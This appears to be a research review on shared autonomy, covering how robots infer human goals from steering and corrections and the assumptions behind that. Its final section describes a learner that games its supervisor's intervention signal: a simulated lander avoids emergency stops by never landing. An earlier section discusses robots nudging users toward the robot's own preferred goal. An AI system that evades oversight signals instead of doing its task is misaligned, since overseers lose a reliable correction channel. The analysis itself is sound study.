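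Sadigh and colleagues studied driving, where a simulated self-driving car had to infer whether another driver was paying attention. The car edged into the neighbouring lane, braked slightly, or crept into a junction to see how the other driver responded. Attentive drivers slowed down or made way, while distracted ones carried on. A car that only observed sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and the reverse. In a user study with drivers who either watched the road or used a phone, active probing identified their state significantly more accurately than observation alone. The meaning of a user's silence depends on whether they are watching, and a robot arm could check this in the same way. Sadigh and colleagues suggest that in shared autonomy a robot might deliberately commit to one goal to see whether the user objects, but say nobody yet knows how willingly people would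 accept this.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, applied information gathering to operators who are doing something else at the same time. Their robot balances moving towards the goal it considers likely with moving to positions where the user's next input would best distinguish the candidate goals. They compared it with plain teleoperation and with a shared-autonomy robot that only pursued the likely goal. Both shared-autonomy robots identified the user's goal and finished the task sooner than under teleoperation. Brooks and Szafir report trade-offs between the two, and neither was better overall. This is a reason to use information-gathering moves sparingly, since a detour takes time whatever it reveals, and a busy user may not respond to it.

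Reducing uncertainty can also be the wrong aim. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) argues that a robot that maximises information gain may keep exploring situations merely because it is unsure about them, even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's real goal. It proposes giving each situation a fixed score for how much a person's behaviour in it would reveal, regardless of how uncertain the robot is. For the arm between the cup and the bowl, turning towards either object would score well as long as the operator still had time to object, while hovering in the middle would score badly no matter how long the robot had been unsure.

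## Do people steer and correct as the models assume?

The cup-and-bowl example assumed that an operator who wanted the cup had a 0.30 chance per second of stopping an arm heading for the bowl, and that a satisfied operator had a 0.02 chance. Real people may behave quite differently. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues identified three assumptions behind methods that learn from corrections: people correct a robot only when it is about to make a mistake, they can tell whether it needs correcting, and they trade precision against physical effort. Models of steering make other assumptions, mainly that operators ignore the robot's help and want the same thing throughout.

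### Do people step in only when the robot is failing?

Wang and colleagues had 60 people each supervise 64 attempts at the task described in the previous section, in which an arm puts coloured shapes into matching holes. (The 2026 timing study's totals differ because it used a larger dataset from 120 people.) The robot's planned motion would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes.

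The robot also moved in one of three styles. "Predictable" motion took the short, efficient path. "Legible" motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell the goal early, and "illegible" motion first headed toward places other than its goal. Ten people saw each combination of style and success rate.

People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and therefore correct it later. With legible motion, the good robot had 16% of its path left when people grabbed it, compared with 4% for the poor robot. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. The study reports no such difference for illegible motion, and it found no sign that legible motion made people step in sooner overall.

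Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a robot with a good record and step in at the first sign of trouble, but let a poor robot continue until it is clearly about to fail. The statistics are weaker than they look, because the analysis treats all 1,950 corrections as independent even though each person supplied dozens. Still, the result casts doubt on any model that assumes people intervene at a single fixed threshold. If people tolerate more from a poor robot, the fact that they haven't intervened halfway through its motion is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

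### Can people tell when a correction is needed?

According to the published analysis, people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's planned failures and 2.8% of the good robot's. They needlessly corrected 2.0% of the poor robot's planned successes and 9.8% of the good robot's. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite in both cases.

However, these rates don't match the study's counts. The poor robot had 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes across its 30 participants. If people had missed 11.3% of the failures and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have corrected about 1,290 attempts, but the paper reports 1,411. It also reports that 4.1% of uncorrected attempts were failures, whereas missing 11.3% of the failures would make that share about 26%.

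The numbers do fit if the paper divided by the wrong totals. Suppose 4.1% is the share of failures that people left uncorrected, and 11.3% is the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures. People then missed 59 failures and left 509 attempts alone, and 59 out of 509 is 11.6%, very close to the published figure. The same switch works for the good robot:

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
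| Failures that people did not correct | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | about 6% | about 6% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Corrections that were needless (average per person) | 2.0% | 9.8% |

With the labels switched, the surprising result disappears. People missed somewhat more of the good robot's failures (p = 0.022), as the researchers had predicted, though the difference is no longer significant when the first four attempts are excluded. They were about equally prone to needless corrections with either robot. The large gaps in the bottom two rows arise mostly because the poor robot failed three times as often. This reading is an inference from the published numbers, and only the raw data could settle it.

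A learning robot needs to know how reliably a person's silence means that its motion was right. Using the switched figures, people stayed silent for about 94% of the poor robot's successes and 4.1% of its failures, so silence was about 23 times as likely with a success as with a failure. For the good robot, it was about 13 times as likely. Before taking silence into account, the odds of success were one to three for the poor robot and three to one for the good one. After a silent attempt, the chance that the motion was right was therefore about 88% for the poor robot and 98% for the good one. Using the labels as published, the chances are 74% and 99%.

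Wang and colleagues advise designers to put less trust in silence, meaning the absence of corrections, when the robot is highly competent. Silence may add less to what such a robot already knows, but the competent robot's uncorrected behaviour was still much more likely to be correct. The advice matters most for a robot that treats its own good record as evidence of the supervisor's approval.

Even on the less favourable reading, people caught almost nine in ten of the planned failures. The conditions helped them, because the right answer was a colour match, they had nothing else to do, and they believed successful attempts would earn them extra money.

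### Do people stop short to save effort?

If someone pushes a robot's mug down from 40 to 30 centimetres and the third assumption holds, the robot should lower the mug further, because the person may have stopped early to save effort.

Wang and colleagues compared how precisely each correction placed the gripper with how much effort it took, measured as torque added up over the correction. More effort was weakly associated with more precision in all six groups. The rank correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Only two, both with the poor robot, were clearly distinguishable from zero, and even a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

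The researchers take this as support for the assumed trade-off, but it is weak support because anyone who holds the arm for longer has more time to line it up, whether or not they mind the effort. The arm was also easy to push, so moving it all the way took little effort. A better test would make people choose between a tiring correction and a less tiring one that left the robot slightly wrong, which nobody in the study had to do. Until someone runs that test on an arm that is hard to push, a designer has little reason to extrapolate from 30 centimetres to 20.

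### Single mistakes or stalled progress?

MILE and similar models compare the robot's next action with a better one. *Q-OIL* tested this on recordings of its eight supervisors, all familiar with teleoperation, who produced 24 simulated runs with about 2,000 attempts. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper in three directions.

To judge the robot's actions, the researchers first trained a reference controller for each task, which they used to estimate how close any situation was to success. By this measure, the robot's individual actions were about equally good just before a takeover and at other times. However, for every participant, progress had levelled off or reversed over the steps leading up to a takeover.

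The researchers turned the finding into a simple intervention model:

P(step in) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

V is the estimated closeness to success, k is how far back the person looks, and δ is the least progress they will accept. The chance α is higher than β. On data the researchers had set aside, the model caught 61% of the moments when people stepped in, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. Most of the moments it flagged were false alarms, as only 17.5% were real interventions, compared with 8.4% for random guessing. Still, these figures imply that people stepped in nearly four times as often at flagged moments as at others, which makes the flags a useful signal.

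Stalling also changes what the robot can infer about the goal from an intervention. In the earlier calculation, the operator's decision to push at all multiplied the odds on the cup by 15, because someone who wanted the bowl had no reason to push. If the arm has stopped halfway between the two, an operator who wants either object sees no progress and is equally likely to step in. Only the direction of the push is then evidence about the goal, and a push to the left should raise the robot's belief in the cup from 0.50 to 0.80. Counting the factor of 15 as well would wrongly raise it to 0.98.

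Wang and Fitzgerald also tried two accounts of how a person's opinion of the robot changes before an intervention. In one, it falls steadily until the person steps in, and in the other, it rises to a peak before falling, as when a robot seems to be doing well and then goes wrong. Value functions trained on comparisons between earlier and later moments predicted corrections well, which is another reason to let an intervention model use recent history.

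### Are corrections good demonstrations?

The corrections in *Q-OIL* were often clumsy. The researchers estimated how many steps the task would still need after each human action and divided that by the number needed after the best action, so a higher ratio meant a worse action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for the demonstrations people had given separately. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from success than before. The human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

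Some of this may be an artefact of the measure. The ratio exaggerates small delays near the end of a task, since losing two steps doubles it when only two steps remain. The reference controller may also grasp an object differently from the way the person prefers. The researchers found that people often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it finally learned, such as gripping an object from the left instead of the right. A robot that treats every correction as the ideal motion may therefore mix incompatible strategies.

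Q-OIL, a learning method, treats corrections as suggestions about where to explore. The robot receives a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, but the ordinary task reward still determines what counts as success. A second value estimate leaves out the bonus and stops it from spreading back to the moments before the takeover. Otherwise the robot would learn to get stuck, because getting stuck prompts a takeover that earns the bonus. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 50% of attempts, while a method without the bonus never completed the task.

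The researchers also tested whether their intervention model could replace people in comparisons of learning methods. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress-based model produced the same ranking of the methods as the people did. Those that intervened at random or after single bad actions produced different rankings. The chance of an exact match by luck is 1 in 720, but the human ranking came from only four people, and another four might have produced a different one.

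The main finding held for all eight participants, so it is probably common among people like them. But they knew how to teleoperate a robot, and the procedure had them step in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If the instructions used those words, the instructions partly produced the result. The robot was also unskilled and had the same goal as its supervisor, so it typically failed by getting stuck. The study has no examples of a different kind of mistake, in which a competent robot moves smoothly towards the wrong cup.

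### Beginners and experts

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some background in robotics, and 5 experienced operators. Participants watched recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels, and could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Every recording included a point where the robot got into trouble. The researchers then continued the simulation from each waypoint to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

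Novices stepped in earliest, reacting to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. The other two groups waited longer because they knew that the robot sometimes frees itself. Their later interventions led to more exploration than the robot managed alone, while the novices' interventions made no significant difference. In one of the tunnels, the robot did better without human help. There it mistakenly revisited a long tunnel instead of entering a new one, and few people noticed.

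Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 participants answered. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask when it needed help.

The experts' patience fits the progress-based model if experts look further back than novices before deciding that a robot is stuck, which would mean a larger k. An expert's early silence would then be weaker evidence of satisfaction than a novice's. But five experts are too few to estimate their k. The study's rules may also have affected people's timing, because an intervention ended the scenario and left no second chance to intervene.

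### Trust

A person's willingness to leave the robot alone also changes during a session. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. Each student saw 71 attempts. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had obstacles in the way. Before each attempt, the student could let the robot go ahead or interrupt and collect the object by joystick. The robot also sometimes asked for help.

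The researchers fitted a model in which each person's trust is either high or low at any moment, using data from 33 of the 39 participants. They dropped the other six for reasons such as constantly checking a phone, so the results describe attentive supervisors. In the fitted model, people with high trust let the robot attempt a hard object 94% of the time, compared with 43% for people with low trust, but trust hardly mattered for easy objects.

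Participants earned 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure, and got nothing for interrupting. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so leaving it alone was worth 1.25 points on average and interrupting was usually a mistake. Interrupting made sense only for participants who thought the robot would succeed less than 57% of the time. These interruptions are therefore better evidence of what participants thought of the robot than of what they wanted. In the model, the chance that a participant has high trust starts at 0.82 and falls to 0.32 if the participant then interrupts an attempt at a hard object.

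Trust was easier to lose than to regain. A failure with an easy object turned high trust into low trust with an estimated probability of 0.71. Success with a hard object restored high trust with a probability of 0.64, but success with easy objects never did. Asking for help with a hard object restored it with a probability of 0.13, but the uncertainty of that estimate is 0.17, so the effect may not exist.

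Mangalindan and colleagues used the model to choose when the robot should ask for help, and tested it with 18 more people. The robot asked about hard objects only when it estimated trust was low. The median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust. However, the robot that ignored trust never asked for help, so the benefit may come from asking about hard objects instead of from tracking trust.

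A difference between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that people corrected the good robot sooner. Supervisors of the shelf robot had to decide before it moved, with only its record to go on, while those who watched the arm with the coloured shapes could wait to see where it went. A bad record may make people quick to stop a robot when they have to judge in advance, but more patient when they can watch for a definite error.

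### Do people who steer ignore the help?

Models of steering usually treat each input as a sign of where the operator wants to go, and assume the operator steers as they would without assistance. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) call this the stationarity assumption and argue that it conflicts with how people learn to control anything. People watch how a machine responds to their inputs and adjust.

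In one experiment, 24 people played a computer game in which they used arrow keys to steer a fast, spiked ball into moving bubbles. In one round, the players had direct control. In another, the ball's motion was an equal mix of the player's command and the computer's. In the last, the computer did all the steering and used the key presses only to infer which bubble the player was after. Players popped more bubbles with each increase in help, and they pressed the keys less when the computer did all the steering.

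Players also changed what they were trying to do with the keys. With direct control, they described detailed tactics such as lining up several bubbles or moving along diagonals. With help, many only sent the ball towards a cluster and left the rest to the computer. A model that assumes the player is aiming at one particular bubble would misread these inputs. The roboticists who learned to steer only where hindsight optimization needed direction made a similar change.

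In a second study, members of the public used a robot arm to pick up a cup while the assistance pulled the arm towards the wrong place. They succeeded by correcting for the pull. This shows that people can adapt to wrong assistance, and that their inputs then reflect the correction as well as their goal. A robot may mistake a push that cancels an unwanted drift for evidence of another goal, just as it may misread a push meant to slow the arm down.

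Some inputs have nothing to do with the task. In the experiments of *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), participants deliberately drove at the edge of safety, and even worked against the system, to see whether it would save them. They were much more careful when they drove without assistance. The researchers had not explained how the system would help, which may have encouraged this testing. What people can see also affects their input. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), people gave no input for 58% of the motion when the robot's goal and planned path were displayed, compared with 33% when they were not.

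One response is to stop assuming any particular kind of user. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, treat the assistance as part of the machine the person controls and analyse how that machine responds to inputs. Another is to estimate the kind of user during the task, as *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) does with "level-k" models. In these models, people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about what their partner will do. A user at the lowest level ignores the robot, as the standard model assumes, while a user at a higher level anticipates its help.

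### Do they keep their goal?

Javdani and colleagues assume that the operator has one goal and that it is the right one. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. An operator may choose a grasp that will slip, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. If the robot knows of a better goal, it could try to persuade the operator by moving towards that goal and seeing whether they follow.

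Their model gives each person an *adaptability* α between 0 and 1. When the robot visibly pursues a different goal from the person's, the person switches to the robot's goal with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. The model also assumes that people remember only the last few steps and must infer the robot's goal from its motion. The robot doesn't know α, so it keeps a belief about both α and the goal.

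Suppose the operator wants the cup and the robot rates the bowl as the better choice. The robot starts by treating five values of α as equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so its average estimate is 0.50. It moves towards the bowl, but the operator keeps steering left. If the operator makes no input errors and the robot's aim is obvious, this rules out a value of 1 and makes the other high values less likely. The average estimate falls to 0.25, then to 0.17 after a second refusal.

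Whether the robot persists with its own choice of goal depends on the penalty for disagreeing with the person. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points to the robot and the other 10, and the robot lost 0.32 points for each step of visible disagreement. It would therefore lose slightly less than the better goal would gain after three steps of disagreement, and more after four. The robot switches to the person's goal if the person seems stubborn, but keeps to its own if they seem likely to follow. Without the penalty it would always head for its own choice, because in this system only the robot's commands move the arm, and the robot uses the joystick input only as information.

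Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 51 people who used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles off a table, three times each. Each person said which bottle the robot should take first, and the experimenters then set the other bottle as the robot's preferred goal. One group worked with a robot that adapted as described, another with one that always went for its preferred bottle, and a third with one that followed the user.

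Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 went along with its choice at least once, and 9 did so on the last attempt. Of the 17 who worked with the robot that followed the user, 15 stuck to their own choice every time. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that ignored them. Trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that followed the user, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

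One objection is that the robot steers the user. The researchers acknowledge that it guides people towards a better strategy, sometimes against their own preference. That may be welcome when the robot has information that one bottle is too heavy to lift. But in the experiment, the bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the one treated as better was whichever the person had not chosen. People gave way when the robot persisted, so the study measures how readily they comply more than whether they recognise good advice. A robot that was wrong about which goal was better would have misled them just as effectively.

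The robot's influence also makes it harder to infer what a person wants. Once the robot has led someone to give up on the cup by moving towards the bowl, that person's later pushes towards the bowl show what they will now accept, but are poor evidence of what they would have chosen alone. A robot that stores those pushes as preferences will offer the bowl first next time. Telling the operator why the bowl is better would avoid much of this problem, but would interrupt them.

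### Inputs nobody meant

Even when a person behaves exactly as a model predicts, the robot may not receive the command they intended. Many wheelchair users cannot use an ordinary joystick and may instead press headrest switches with their head or sip and puff on a tube. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall point out in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) that most shared-control systems treat the resulting signal as what the person meant, even though both the interface and a motor impairment can distort it.

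Their model separates the two:

P(a | measured) ∝ P(a) · Σ P(measured | intended) · P(intended | a)

Here, a is the movement the person wants from the robot, "intended" is the physical action they mean to make, such as a soft puff, and "measured" is what the interface records. The sum runs over all the actions they might have intended. P(intended | a) allows for people who misremember which action produces which movement, and P(measured | intended) allows for slips between the action they intend and the one the interface records. The researchers estimate both probabilities separately for each user.

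Suppose an operator's hand sometimes fails to push left, so that the interface records 30% of their intended left pushes as right pushes, and never the reverse. Someone who wants the cup intends to push left 80% of the time, and someone who wants the bowl 20% of the time. The interface then records a left push with probability 0.56 for the cup and 0.14 for the bowl, so a left push still favours the cup by four to one. It records a right push with probability 0.44 for the cup and 0.86 for the bowl, so a right push favours the bowl by only about two to one. If the cup and bowl were equally likely at first, the robot's belief in the bowl after one right push should be 0.66, but a robot that ignored the recording errors would put it at 0.80. Lowering β for this user would be the wrong remedy, because it would also discount the reliable left pushes.

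Gopinath and colleagues used the model to intercept commands that looked like slips. If the system inferred with high confidence that the person had meant something else, it blocked the command or replaced it with the inferred one. In a study with ten people, this reduced the time they needed, their mental workload and the number of times they switched control modes. But the system relies on prior knowledge of what the person is likely to be doing. The more certain that knowledge is, the more an unusual but deliberate command will look like a slip.

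The same distortions affect people who supervise. If a puff is too weak to register, the robot records no correction even though the person tried to object. And if reaching for the arm is slow or painful, the cost c of stepping in is high, so the robot should infer little from the lack of a correction, even when the interface works perfectly.

### Which assumptions survive?

The assumption that people intervene because something has gone wrong is fairly well supported, provided that they are attentive and errors are easy to see. It held up well when the right answer was a matching colour, but less well in the tunnels, where even recognising a mistake took judgement. The assumption that a single bad action triggers the intervention looks wrong for robots that get stuck, but remains a reasonable first guess for a robot heading smoothly towards the wrong object.

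The chance that a supervisor steps in varies with the robot's record and the supervisor's experience and current trust, rather than staying fixed. There is too little evidence to say by how much it varies for any new person. A designer who cannot measure these things should give less weight to a lack of correction than a fitted model suggests. Corrections are safer to use as evidence of which way to change the motion than as examples of how to perform it. The assumption about effort is largely untested.

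When people steered, the assumption that their goal stays fixed was accurate as long as the robot followed them, but not when it guided them toward a different goal. The assumption that people ignore the robot's help is most reasonable when the help is weak or unfamiliar. It becomes less accurate with practice, because people learn what the robot will do for them and stop doing it themselves.

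## What goes wrong when the robot reads the person wrongly?

An operator can correct many of a robot's mistakes by continuing to steer. If the robot expects steadier steering than the operator can manage, it becomes confident too soon, but a few more inputs usually fix its belief. More input may not help if the robot has no way to represent what the operator wants, or if its training rewards the wrong behaviour.

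### When the true goal is missing from the list

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a person using a joystick to open a drawer with a robot arm whose list of possible goals contained only a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad lay beside the drawer, so the robot moved the right way at first. As the person turned towards the drawer, the robot's confidence that they wanted the notepad kept rising. The arm got stuck, with the person steering towards the drawer and the robot pulling towards the notepad.

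This certainty comes from the rescaling step in Bayes' rule. If every goal on the list fits the person's behaviour poorly, the one that fits best still ends up with most of the probability.

Suppose a spoon lies between the cup and the bowl, slightly to the left, and the robot's list of goals contains only the cup and the bowl. The operator steers towards the spoon with six pushes to the left and four to the right. Each push shifts the odds by a factor of four, so the two extra pushes to the left bring the odds on the cup to 16 to one and the robot's belief in it to 0.94. But someone who wants the cup would produce this sequence with a probability of only 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.0004, which is less than half the probability for someone pushing at random (0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001).

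A robot can use this mismatch as a warning. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate β along with the objective, instead of fixing it in advance:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(u | x; θ, β) · b(θ, β)

A β of zero corresponds to random choice. If β is near zero even for the best-fitting objective, the person probably cares about something the robot has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector θ at one so that β can be compared across objectives.

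One example of the method uses a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. Its model of the task has three features: efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup low, the robot put most of the probability on the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less exact demonstration of the same preference also led to the right weights, with a somewhat lower β. When a simulated demonstrator kept the cup away from the person's body, which none of the three features measured, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

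A robot that detects this could stop and ask what the person wants, or discard the input and carry on. Averaging over β has much the same effect as discarding the input, because the robot learns nothing from an input at β = 0.

The warning can fail when the operator's pushes partly fit the wrong objective. If the spoon lay further to the left and the operator pushed left seven times and right three times, the pushes would fit the cup better than chance, and the robot might attribute the mismatch to clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to be worse when the robot can represent many different objectives, since one of them will usually fit. The robot then needs more input, and more varied input, to detect that no single objective explains all of it.

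Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the idea to steering. Their method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), estimates a separate β for each task the robot knows:

β̂ = t · k / (2 · (λ + excess cost))

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of values in each command. The excess cost is the cost of the person's route so far, completed as well as possible, minus the cost of the best route from the start. Dividing by time allows for the small errors that even a good operator accumulates, and the constant λ keeps the estimate low at the beginning.

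CASA then uses blending to help with the most probable task. The operator's share of control is 1/β̂, or all of it if β̂ is below 1. Suppose the operator has steered in three directions for ten steps and λ is negligible. If the excess cost for the cup is 3, β̂ is 5 and the operator keeps 20% of the control. If the excess cost is 30, β̂ is 0.5 and the operator keeps full control, even if the cup fits the steering better than the bowl does.

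In a simulation, Zurek and colleagues moved a robot arm along the best route to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The probability the robot assigned to one of the known goals soon reached 1, so a robot that used this probability to set its share of control would have taken over completely. The estimates of β stayed low for all the known goals, so CASA would have left the operator in charge.

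Eleven people, most with technical backgrounds, then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, CASA did no worse than ordinary blending and significantly better than no assistance. The other two tasks were reaching an unknown goal and pouring from a cup, a skill the robot had not learned. On these tasks, people pressed fewer keys with CASA than with blending (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005). CASA's results here were about the same as with no assistance, so its advantage over blending came from not interfering.

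When the robot doesn't interfere, it can also observe the new task. Participants demonstrated each new task five times, and the robot learned a cost function from the demonstrations and added it to its list. With the new cost functions, CASA required less effort than unaided control but did not make people more accurate at reaching the new goal.

CASA did less well in a later test by Jonnavittula and colleagues, in which ten people used a real robot arm for kitchen tasks. They poured soup with a robot that could help only with dropping a lemon into a pan, then stirred with one that could help only with dropping and pouring. CASA's confidence stayed close to the maximum the experimenters allowed, so the robot kept helping with the wrong task, and people took longer than they did without help.

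One reason may be the scale of the costs. CASA had learned a separate cost function for each skill, and if λ is small, halving all the costs in one function doubles its β̂. A threshold of 1 therefore means little unless the cost functions share a scale.

SARI, proposed by Jonnavittula and colleagues, uses a simpler test. A classifier trained on recordings of earlier tasks, and on distorted copies of those recordings, estimates whether the current motion resembles any of the earlier tasks. SARI's confidence on the new tasks was significantly lower than CASA's, and nine of the ten participants preferred SARI. However, the researchers compared their own method with their own implementation of CASA. In a separate test with a simulated operator, SARI's performance declined as the number of skills grew to eight.

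Any method that withdraws help when behaviour looks strange puts unsteady operators at a disadvantage. Zurek and colleagues point out that an operator whose inputs are very noisy may look like someone doing a new task, even when the task is a known one. The robot would then stop helping the people who need it most. Modelling each person's interface errors separately, as Gopinath and colleagues do, might reduce this problem.

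None of these papers compares steering with correcting, but judging from the models, a missing goal is probably more likely to go unnoticed when the operator only corrects. Steering provides so many inputs that a poor fit can show within seconds, although the robot's wrong help gets in the operator's way at once. An operator who only corrects may push once in a minute, and a single odd push could be a slip. If the spoon lies beyond the bowl, the operator also has no reason to push while the arm heads towards the bowl, and the robot takes their silence as evidence that they want the bowl.

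### When the robot misjudges the person's options

A robot can consider the right objective and still reject it if the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the example of someone steering a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are difficult, and the best they can manage is to spill three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have carried the cup any way they liked will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

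Suppose the robot considers two equally likely objectives, spilling as little coffee as possible and spilling as much as possible, with each quarter of a cup worth one unit. It assumes that the person could spill nothing, a quarter, a half, three quarters or everything. With β = 1, someone who wants to keep the coffee spills three quarters with probability 0.03, and someone who wants to spill it does so with probability 0.23. After seeing the person spill three quarters, the robot therefore believes with probability 0.88 that they want to spill the coffee. If it knew that the person could only spill three quarters or everything, the two probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27, and it would believe with probability 0.73 that they want to keep the coffee.

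Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, sort such errors into classes and measure how much harm each does. They simulated a person who demonstrates routes across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot that infers from the route how much the person minds lava and long journeys. The classes depend on whether the robot assumes too many or too few options, and on whether the best route in either set was open to the person:

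| Class | Options the robot assumes | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | too few | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | too many | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | some missing, some extra | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | too many | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | some missing, some extra | no | 2.059 |

Regret here is the reward the robot loses by being wrong about which options the person had. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to move the robot's belief towards the truth. Freedman and colleagues leave out cases in which the person does something the robot considers impossible. In those cases the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

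B3 does the most harm because it is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. In one example, the person must choose between two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route, but it imagines several routes that are shorter than the chosen one and have less lava. It infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, when in fact the person dislikes both. Such cases are rare. The median regret was zero in every class, and a single case accounts for about half of B3's total regret.

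The robot can also misread a person because of a small difference in which routes each of them considers. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot treated reaching the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. It therefore took the person's long route through lava as a sign of what they liked, and its regret was 0.666.

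Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to assume that people have many options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite. Their robot compares what the person did only with similar or simpler alternatives, such as noisier versions of the same motion. They prove that if the person always picks the best available option, a robot can become certain of the wrong objective when it assumes too many options, but will at worst learn nothing when it assumes too few.

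The regret figures partly support Jonnavittula and Losey. A robot that assumes too many options is in class A2 only if the person could have done the best thing. Otherwise it is in B2, where the average regret was 0.228. A robot that only leaves options out is always in A1, where the average was 0.04. People who steer an arm with limited equipment or limited movement often can't do the best thing, so assuming fewer options looks safer for them. With only 24 cases in each class, though, the difference between these two averages could easily be due to chance.

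Studies also reach opposite conclusions about how confident a robot becomes when it assumes the person has fewer options than they really have. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, such robots tended to be overconfident, but Jonnavittula and Losey prove that they are too cautious. The results may differ because the proof assumes that the robot models the person as a perfect chooser, while the simulated robots allowed for mistakes.

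Watching a person for longer is a slow way for a robot to learn what they can do, because people usually demonstrate only what they prefer. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate this for a person who can either tilt a mug or turn it upside down, and much prefers to tilt it (β = 5, with a difference of one unit). Even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen the mug turned over.

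A robot is probably more likely to misjudge which options a person had when it learns from corrections than when it learns from steering, although neither paper tests this. A joystick allows a limited set of commands at any moment, and a designer can list them. The options behind a correction include every path a push could produce, every moment at which the person could have pushed, and doing nothing. The robot may also be wrong about whether the person could push. If the arm was out of reach, the lack of a correction doesn't show that the operator approved. Steering can also mislead the robot. When a two-axis joystick is set to move the gripper, the operator can't use it to rotate the gripper, and a robot that compares their input with all possible motions may conclude that they don't care about the gripper's angle.

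### When avoiding interventions becomes the task

Some learning methods train the robot to avoid interventions without inferring what the person wants. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows how this can fail, using a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. A simulated supervisor presses an emergency stop whenever the craft descends too fast close to the ground. The craft learns to stay away from the ground to avoid being stopped, so it never lands.

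To explain this, the researchers describe each way of behaving by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting for less. Call this list of frequencies d. If φ(s, a) is the chance that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in situation s, the overall rate of intervention is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The possible lists d form a many-sided solid, a *polytope*. The rate I(d) is a weighted sum, so the lists with the lowest rate make up one *face* of the solid, which may be a single corner or a whole side. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the ideal action, the face is a single point, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task perfectly. If the supervisor objects only to one dangerous action, the face is large. Landing gently, hovering forever and any mixture of the two then all have an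 intervention rate of zero.

A robot trained only to avoid interventions has no basis for choosing one point on the face over another. RLIF, the method the researchers criticise, breaks the tie by favouring behaviour that is as random as possible, which has nothing to do with landing. The researchers prove that if the face contains more than one point, any fixed rule for choosing among them will be wrong for some task.

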